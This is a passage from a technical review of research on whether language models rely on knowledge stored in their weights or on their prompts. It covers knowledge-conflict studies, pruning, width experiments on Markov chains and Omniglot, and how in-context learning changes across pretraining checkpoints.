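Among model families, the trend was strongest in the Qwen3 base models, with an average correlation of 0.85, and weakest in GPT-2, at 0.20. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a similar trend in two families of models that take both images and text.

### Ability and preference

When a prompt contradicts a model's stored knowledge, the answer shows which source the model favoured in that case, but the model may have been able to use either. Changing only the wording can reverse the result. The post-trained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters never gave the stored capital when Fouilhé and colleagues asked their usual question, but it did so 95% of the time when they replaced the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course". In the Pythia family, the gap between the most and least favourable wording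 grew from 23 points at 160 million parameters to 90 points at 12 billion. When the prompt stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model chose it at least 85% of the time.

The larger Pythia models could readily use either the prompt or stored knowledge, and the prompt's wording determined which they used. Results from a single prompt format therefore can't show that a model generally relies on stored knowledge over the prompt, let alone that it is unable to use the prompt.

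The influence of stored knowledge also depends on the task. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) asked models to turn given data into text. Larger models were better at judging whether the data were true, but false data lowered one AI judge's quality ratings of the texts by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A second AI judge's ratings showed an effect three to four times larger. Instructions don't fully control which source a model uses. In *Task Matters* (2025), models did worse when they had to contradict what they knew, and passages in the prompt still influenced them when they were told to rely on their own knowledge.

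A large commercial model can learn a new labelling from the prompt even when examples damage its use of the familiar one. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested four such models on classifying pictures. As the number of examples grew, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy with ordinary labels fell from 88% to 12%, then partly recovered. With arbitrary labels, all four models improved as examples were added, and with eight examples they scored between 50% and 89%, where chance is 25%.

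Training after the base model is finished can shift the preference in either direction. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions:

| Post-trained version | Average change in stored answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −12.7 points |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +20.9 points |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −5.0 points |

Every model received plain text without its usual chat format and was limited to ten tokens, so the results may misrepresent how chat and reasoning models behave in ordinary use. Still, the Ministral and Qwen3 results differ in sign under the same conditions, so "instruction tuning" is too broad a category to have one effect.

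The content of the training data is a likely reason. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on earlier context, and suggested that this teaches models to give less weight to the user's text. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) instead fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes with supporting passages in the prompt. At every size, the models became more accurate when a passage was correct and generally less robust when it was wrong. Such training can therefore change how much a model relies on its prompt without any change in size.

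### Cutting a model down

Comparing separately trained models mixes the effects of size with those of training. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) avoided this by pruning trained models, which means setting a share of their weights to zero. They used OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded how much they could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

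| Task | Weights they could remove |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts with no supporting text | 30–40% |
| Answering from a supporting passage | 50–60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts a stored fact | 70% |
| Learning a numerical rule from 32 examples | 60–70% |

Each question came with a worked example, and when the passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge, the example's answer came from the passage. This indicated which source to use, so the test measures the model's ability to use the passage more than its preference for it. Pruning even improved one model's accuracy on contradictory passages by 9.7%, perhaps because it weakened the competing stored answers.

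Separately trained OPT models showed a similar difference. Recall was more than 5% lower with 13 billion parameters than with 30 billion, but a model with 6.7 billion could replace the largest one on questions with a supporting passage. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas a small set of parameters can be reused to learn many tasks from the prompt. The storage view makes the same assumption.

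The two studies cover different ranges of model size, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that task learning needs a large model. A model with 6.7 billion parameters may have most of what these tasks require, while one with 350 million may not. Pruning also shows only which weights a trained model needs, not whether a network of the pruned size would have learned the same abilities from scratch.

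### Why small models lose rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, address that last question. They trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some much rarer than others. Any of the networks could represent any one task. In their theory, a network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as

utility = frequency of the task × variance that the feature explains

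Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each explain variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so a network of width 4 uses all its capacity on the common task and learns nothing of the rare one. A network of width 5 can start to learn the rare task. More training doesn't help the narrower network, and in the experiments its loss did not improve even in runs ten times as long.

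This happens during training through interference between tasks. A small network learns something from each batch of rare examples, but it still has errors to correct on the common tasks, and those corrections overwrite the new features before the next rare batch. A larger network has almost finished learning the common tasks, so they produce only weak updates, and what it learned from the rare task survives until the next rare batch and accumulates.

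Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, into which they inserted two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks, and they also solved problems unseen in training. Updates from ordinary text often pointed along the direction that mattered for the comparison task in a model with 20 million parameters, but were almost perpendicular to it in a model with 1 billion. The overlap in the smaller model is the kind of interference that the competition view describes, here between common and rare tasks.

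The inserted tasks had fixed answers, so these experiments concern what models learn in their weights. They can explain why larger models store a greater number of obscure facts, and so have more knowledge that can conflict with a prompt. They may also be relevant to in-context learning. Text that redefines familiar labels and then uses them consistently is presumably rare, so a small model might never retain the ability to follow it. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest that memorizing can support generalization, because a model that retains individual examples for longer has more chance to find what they have in common. They also note that making a task more frequent in the training data might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

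### Storing more and overriding more

These results are compatible with those from the toy models because the training data differ. Most of the toy experiments trained a network on a fixed set of tasks, and memorizing those tasks gave the lowest loss. Language models train on text that keeps introducing new names, facts and formats. However much a model has memorized, it can predict such text better by using what came earlier in the document. Training therefore rewards both memorization and in-context learning, and a larger model has the capacity to improve at both.

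Whether stored knowledge or the prompt prevails can then vary with the prompt, as the weight α does in Chan, Chen and colleagues' formula. An example with invented numbers shows how a larger model can resist a false statement more than a smaller one, yet adapt more to flipped examples. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the stored answer equal the strength of the stored knowledge minus the evidence in the prompt. One false statement adds 3 to the evidence for either model. A flipped example adds 0.05 for the small model and 0.2 for the large one, which learns better from examples.

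| Model | Stored strength | After one false statement | After 32 flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | −1 (follows the prompt) | 0.4 (keeps the stored answer) |
| Large | 4 | 1 (keeps the stored answer) | −2.4 (follows the prompt) |

The large model keeps its answer about the Polish capital but adopts the flipped labels, while the small one changes its answer and does not adopt the labels. This would reconcile Fouilhé and colleagues' results with Wei and colleagues', but no study here has measured both quantities in the same models. Doing so would require a family of models that differ only in size, facts that all of them know, and prompts ranging from one contradictory statement to many consistent examples.

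## Whether larger models lose in-context learning sooner or later

Experiments on width seem to give conflicting results about whether wider models lose in-context learning (ICL) sooner. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the MLP blocks, memorizing replaced generalizing at larger numbers of tasks. When Singh and colleagues widened the embedding in 2023, ICL faded more slowly. The table shows what each view predicts when one quantity grows while the rest stay fixed. "Sooner" means memorizing displaces ICL after less training.

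| What grows | Storage | Speed | Complexity | Competition | Working memory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP width | Sooner | Sooner, if memorizing gains more speed | Sooner | Sooner | Sooner | More memorizing on urns and Markov chains |
| Embedding width | Sooner | Either | Sooner | Later | Either | Later on Omniglot, more memorizing on Markov chains |
| Depth | Sooner | Either | Sooner | No change | Either | No consistent effect on Omniglot |
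| State size alone | No change | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Later | Untested |
| Number of tasks, M | Later or never | Later | Later | Sooner, if crowding is the only cause | No prediction | Later |

Most of the predictions are inferences from the accounts given earlier, and only the last column contains measurements. All five views can explain the result for MLP width, so it can't be used to choose between them. Embedding width is more informative because the competition view predicts the opposite of what the storage and complexity views predict.

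### Wider networks on Markov chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, tested embedding width on another task. They trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains with ten symbols each, and found the same four strategies that Gibson and colleagues later analysed. With 128 chains, transition counting appeared after about 600 steps. Predictions on new chains then slowly got worse as memorizing took over. This rise and decline occurred mostly with 32 to 1,024 chains. With 2,048 chains, memorizing had not noticeably appeared by the end of training.

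Widening the embedding from 64 to 256 made the network memorize more. Transition counting appeared only with at least 1,024 chains, compared with 64 in the narrower network. Park and colleagues gave all networks the same amount of compute, which they estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many parameters, so it trained for roughly 6,700 steps instead of 108,000, which means longer training can't be the reason it memorized more.

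They also varied the MLP width while keeping the embedding at 64. Transition counting appeared with as few as 32 chains when each MLP block had 16 hidden units, but not even with 64 chains when each had 1,024, which agrees with the urn experiments. Changing the number of attention heads to 1 or 16 made little difference, although Park and colleagues had expected extra heads to let the network support more strategies at once. A different way of encoding positions raised the number of chains required from 64 to 256, so design details that hardly affect size can also matter.

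"Sooner" also depends on how training is measured. When Park and colleagues compared networks after 10,000 steps each, the larger ones seemed better at generalizing, as Kirsch and colleagues had found in 2022. At equal compute this advantage disappeared, and smaller networks generalized more readily. The two measures can also give opposite answers about transience. Suppose a hypothetical small network loses ICL after 40,000 steps, and one with 16 times as many parameters loses it after 10,000. The larger network loses ICL after a quarter as many steps but four times as much compute.

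Park and colleagues conclude that the minimum size in the 2022 experiments was an artefact of comparing networks after the same number of training steps. This may be only part of the explanation, because the small networks could also have had too little state for the 2022 task. A network can count transitions between ten symbols with 100 numbers, but learning to classify images from a prompt may require thousands.

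### Why the width experiments disagree

The Markov chain results don't fit a simple pattern in which wider MLPs favour memorizing and wider embeddings favour ICL. Widening the embedding in a standard transformer also widens the MLP blocks, which usually have four hidden units for every embedding coordinate. This change seems to protect ICL on Omniglot but promotes memorizing on Markov chains, so the part of the model that researchers widened can't fully explain the different results.

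Memorizing gives a network at most a slight advantage on Omniglot, but a clearly lower loss on urns and Markov chains. Extra capacity may let a network gain more of that advantage. On Omniglot there is little to gain, so other effects of width, such as less interference between circuits, could matter more. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that ICL persisted once they removed the small advantage of stored associations, which fits this explanation. However, none of these studies varied both width and the advantage of memorizing.

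The measures of memorization differ too. Omniglot experiments test ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) separately, so both scores can rise, as they did in the wider networks. Wurgaft and colleagues instead use the scale described earlier, from 0 (generalizing) to 1 (memorizing):

position = ½ × [1 + (distance from generalizing − distance from memorizing) / distance between the two]

A network can't move towards both ends of this scale at once. Park and colleagues' analysis also concentrates on sequences from training tasks, where a network that kept the general method but used it only on new tasks would look like a memorizer. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because they tested new chains and found that performance declined.

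The explanations based on interference, speed and state are all untested as accounts of this conflict, because the width experiments didn't separate them.

### Networks that keep in-context learning

ICL doesn't always fade, even when a small network could memorize everything. In 2024, Bryan Chan and colleagues trained two-layer transformers for millions of steps on prompts that always contained the answer. On artificial vectors, with one labelled example per prompt, the networks kept ICL. On Omniglot, with two labelled examples per prompt, ICL weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared.

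In their theory, a network comes to rely on whichever source has the lower error for a given input. ICL is harder with two labelled examples in the prompt than with one, because the network has to choose between them instead of copying the only label. They did not confirm that this difference caused the decline on Omniglot.

The theory also predicts when an item should switch from ICL to IWL. Suppose an item has occurred N times in training, and there are C possible labels. The best predictor that uses only the item then has an avoidable loss of about

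((C − 1)/2) × (ln N)/N

The in-context predictor has a minimum loss that doesn't shrink with N, because attention always gives some weight to irrelevant examples. With ten labels and one irrelevant example out of eight, this minimum is 0.028 at one of the paper's settings for attention strength. If labels never vary, the loss from memorizing is about 0.21 after 100 occurrences, 0.031 after 1,000 and 0.004 after 10,000. It falls below the in-context minimum after roughly 1,100 occurrences. An item that appears in one prompt in a thousand reaches that count after about 1.1 million prompts, and an item that appears in one in a million reaches it after about 1.1 billion.

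The experiments followed this pattern. Networks stopped using ICL for common items before rare ones, and raising the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 made ICL last longer. When the inputs were noisy enough, memorizing never became more accurate than ICL, and ICL did not fade. On Omniglot, with 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones, networks never showed ICL for the common characters. Each common character appeared about 200 times in the first 200 steps, while a rare character took about 100,000 steps to appear that often.

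Network size doesn't appear in these formulas, but it could change the timing of the switch in two ways. A larger network may need fewer occurrences to memorize an item, which would make the switch happen earlier. It may also be better at ignoring irrelevant examples, which would lower the in-context minimum and delay the switch.

### Does generalization last when there are many tasks?

Above the task diversity threshold M*, a network generalizes for as long as most experiments run. Raventós and colleagues argued in 2023 that further training only brings the network closer to the generalizing predictor, but Wurgaft and colleagues argued in 2025 that the network slowly drifts towards memorizing.

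The 2023 evidence on long training comes from the small regression network, whose threshold was about 2,900 tasks. With few tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The time it took to get closest grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. Above 1,024 tasks this relationship no longer held, and the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended after 2 million steps. Networks above the threshold also had learning curves similar to those of a network that received new tasks in every sequence. Raventós and colleagues inferred a real difference in how networks learn above and below the threshold, though they noted that their runs were finite and that the learning rate fell towards the end.

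Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on the urn task and found that, even with many urns, the networks moved slowly towards memorizing on the scale above, as their formula predicts.

The two findings could both be true of the same network. Suppose the ideal predictors are 0.020 apart, and a network's distances from them change as follows:

| Point in training | Distance from generalizing | Distance from memorizing | Position on the scale |
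|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.35 |

The network has moved closer to the generalizing predictor, as Raventós and colleagues found, and also towards the memorizing end of the scale, as Wurgaft and colleagues found. This can happen because the network approaches both predictors, but the memorizing one faster. This pattern is easiest to miss when there are many tasks, because the two predictors are then nearly the same. It is unknown whether the pattern explains the dispute, because the groups also studied different tasks.

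The 2023 runs limit how fast the threshold could drift. Extending training from 500,000 to 2 million steps did not change it. If the time to transience grew as M^p, four times as much training would multiply the threshold by 4^(1/p), which is 4 when p is 1 and 2 when p is 2. A shift of less than a factor of two therefore requires p to be greater than 2. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues allows p to be this large because the loss advantage shrinks as M grows.

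If networks always drift from ICL to memorization eventually, greater size may only make them lose ICL sooner. If ICL instead becomes permanent above some threshold number of tasks, as Gibson and colleagues' extrapolation suggests, a larger network might lose ICL at a number of tasks where a smaller one would keep it forever.

### Language models during pretraining

Few studies follow ICL through the pretraining of language models. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) does so for 17 training runs, using saved checkpoints of models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters. The task uses invented word endings. A prompt might define -il as "small", -or as "big", -um as "one" and -nak as "many". It then shows made-up words for "small one", "small many" and "big one", and asks for the "big many" form of *wug*. The correct answer is *wug-or-nak*. A model that copies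 the endings of the closest example, "big one", answers *wug-or-um*. The endings change from prompt to prompt, so the weights can't contain the answer.

The study measured how often the model ranked the correct form first among four choices (chance is 25%) and whether it could write the form without being given choices. The study also tested the effect of blocking attention to one part of the prompt at a time. If blocking the requested word ("many") changes the model's preference more than blocking the closest example's ending, the question influences the answer more than the example does.

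In OLMo-2 7B, the abilities appeared in this order:

| Ability | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Copies the made-up word | 11 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt has already shown | 224 billion |
| The question has more influence than the closest example | Between 336 and 630 billion |
| Chooses the missing combination more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination in at least 15% of answers | 3.6 trillion |

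On a new set of prompts, accuracy passed chance at 1.8 trillion tokens. At the end of the main training stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model ranked the correct form first in 53% of prompts and wrote it in 17%. The released model, which was trained further on different data, ranked it first in 69% and wrote it in 30%.

The tendency to copy the closest example declined during training. At 9 billion tokens, the attention heads that most favoured the copied answer added 0.71 to its log-odds over the correct one, and by 336 billion they added less than 0.10. But the model replaced copying with a better way of using the prompt, not with stored answers. The heads kept some influence, since switching them off had as large an effect at about 1 trillion tokens as at 168 billion.

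The closest example's influence fluctuated in some other runs. In OLMo-2 13B, it briefly exceeded the question's again at 630 billion tokens. In SmolLM3 3B, it grew again later in training but did not exceed the question's. Neither run had the sustained fall towards chance seen in the Omniglot experiments.

The results across sizes are harder to interpret, because the runs differ in length and data:

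| Model | Question first has more influence | Accuracy first above chance |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | Never | Never |
| OLMo-2 7B | 630 billion tokens | 1.7 trillion tokens |
| OLMo-2 13B | 336 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| OLMo-3 7B | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Comma v0.1 7B | 545 billion | 818 billion |
| SmolLM3 3B | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| Pythia, 1.4B to 12B | Never | Never |

These are the first checkpoints to pass each mark, so they can be later than the estimates from fitted curves given above. Yang and colleagues point out that Pythia 12B copies while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B gives the correct form. But training of the Pythia models stopped at 300 billion tokens, before OLMo-2 7B had made even the first of these changes, so their failure doesn't show that size is irrelevant. Within some families, the final models improve with size. The correct form ranked first in 34%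 of prompts for Qwen3 0.6B, 86% for the 1.7B model and 100% for the 8B model. In OLMo-2, the figures were 11% at 1B, 69% at 7B and 79% at 13B.

Park and colleagues found a similar ranking when they tested Llama 3.1 models on Markov chains. When the prompt only listed the symbols, the model with 405 billion parameters predicted the next symbol best and the one with 8 billion did worst. They tested only finished models, so the results can't show whether any of them had been better earlier in training.

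The invented endings also can't show whether a model increasingly prefers stored knowledge when it conflicts with the prompt. The clearest sign of such a shift comes from a fine-tuning experiment by Bryan Chan and colleagues, who trained Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorize where eight people live. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models prompts that named a different, invented city for each person. The original model repeated the invented city all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorized city twice, and produced a garbled name twice. So memorization can override ICL for particular facts, although repeated fine-tuning on eight examples is a poor approximation of pretraining.

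### Tokens the model has never seen

Anand and colleagues found that one form of ICL, which they call structural ICL, disappears during ordinary pretraining. Structural ICL is the ability to use a token's place in a sentence when its embedding carries no information. For example, a reader can tell that *gluck* is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing the word.

Researchers tested checkpoints of MultiBERTs, a set of language models that learn by filling in missing words. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal vectors for ordinary sentences. They then replaced the noun and adjective in simple sentences with random embeddings. The classifier's accuracy on these substitutes rose early in the language model's training and fell to chance by the end. They report the same decline in Pythia 1.4B.

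For familiar words, the models also came to rely less on context. A middle layer can use the surrounding words and the embedding layer can't, but the middle layer's advantage almost vanished with training, and faster for common words than for rare ones. In sentences with the noun and adjective swapped, such as "the happy is dog", the models increasingly classified each word by its usual part of speech instead of its position.

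This decline is compatible with the improvement in OLMo-2. The made-up words in the endings task consist of familiar tokens, so the model has useful embeddings for every piece. A random embedding may resemble trained ones early on but differ from them more as training changes the other embeddings. The model might then fail because it can't process the vector, even if it could still use the sentence's structure. Anand and colleagues preserved the ability in small networks by regularly resetting the embeddings during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

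In those small networks, ordinary ICL usually survived to some extent after structural ICL disappeared, but it also disappeared when word frequencies were very uneven, with a Zipf exponent of at least 1.5. The MultiBERT checkpoints provide no evidence about the effect of model size because Anand and colleagues did not compare larger and smaller versions.

### Why pretraining may differ

Ordinary text lacks the fixed set of tasks that makes small networks likely to lose in-context learning. Documents also usually repeat only a few times, if at all, whereas the network in the 2023 Omniglot runs answered a query about each character roughly a million times.

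Words and facts recur in training data, some much more often than others. In 4 trillion tokens, a phrase that makes up one token in a million occurs 4 million times, and one that makes up one in 10 billion occurs 400 times. If a model needed 1,100 occurrences to switch from context to memory, as in the example above, it would memorize the common phrase early and still depend on context for the rare one at the end of training. Training longer, or using a larger model that memorizes from fewer occurrences, would extend memorization to rarer phrases. On this account, language models stop relying on the prompt for one word or fact at a time, while their general ability to learn from it can keep improving.

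Using knowledge stored in the weights also helps a model predict some text throughout pretraining. Bryan Chan and colleagues note that the start of a document offers no useful context, so a model has to rely on stored knowledge there. If it can't cleanly separate such cases from similar ones with useful context, it may rely on stored knowledge in those too.

Weight decay could either preserve ICL or make it fade. Moderate weight decay preserved ICL in the 2023 Omniglot experiments, but in Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, a penalty on attention makes ICL fade. Anand and colleagues found that regularization did not preserve structural ICL. We therefore can't predict that large models will keep ICL just because they are pretrained with weight decay.

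The strongest reason to expect losses is the amount of training that small models now receive. In 2022, DeepMind researchers estimated that about 20 tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed compute budget. Developers often go far beyond that, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained:

| Checkpoint | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 300 billion | 25 |
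| OLMo-2 7B | 3.9 trillion | About 560 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 2.5 trillion | About 7,000 |

If in-context learning fades with prolonged training, the small models should lose it first. OLMo-2 7B had not lost it, since its accuracy on the endings task was still rising at about 28 times the 2022 ratio. SmolLM2 360M almost always fails that task, but without its earlier checkpoints we can't tell whether it ever did better. SmolLM2 1.7B did not reach chance at any checkpoint, so it failed to learn the skill rather than losing it.

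The smallest model, with 360M parameters, could still learn the skill after heavy training. Yang and colleagues trained it on another billion tokens, 3% of them from documents that defined endings and then used them. By the end, it wrote the missing form in most prompts. Continued training on ordinary text did not have this effect. For this skill, the content of the training data mattered more than the number of tokens the model had already seen.

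### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could train small networks with every combination of embedding width and MLP width on two versions of a task. In one version, memorizing and ICL would have the same best loss, as when the matching image in an Omniglot prompt is identical to the query. In the other, memorizing would have a clear advantage. They would first match learning speeds across widths, as in the test proposed earlier. To rule out effects of the learning-rate schedule, they could keep the rate constant in the main runs and lower it only in short side runs from saved checkpoints.

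If wide embeddings still prolonged ICL in both versions, weaker competition would be a good explanation. If they prolonged it only when the losses were equal, the advantage of memorizing would explain why the Omniglot and Markov chain results differ. If the effect vanished once the speeds matched, it would be due to learning speed. Repeating the comparison with a larger state but nearly the same number of parameters, which some forms of linear attention allow, would test the working-memory view. Each test should include plots of accuracy on new tasks, recall of stored answers, and distance from each ideal predictor against both steps and compute.

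The previous section suggested comparing models within one family. For language models, this would also require training them on the same text in the same order. Researchers could insert invented facts at controlled frequencies, then test every checkpoint with prompts that contradict those facts and with prompts that teach an entirely new rule. They could then compare models that have seen a fact equally often and know it equally well. They would count ICL as lost if a model's score fell from its best by more than scores vary between random starts.

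The heavily trained small models would take relatively little compute. Training a 100-million-parameter model on 5,000 tokens per parameter takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, one-fortieth of what a 10-billion-parameter model needs for just 20 tokens per parameter.
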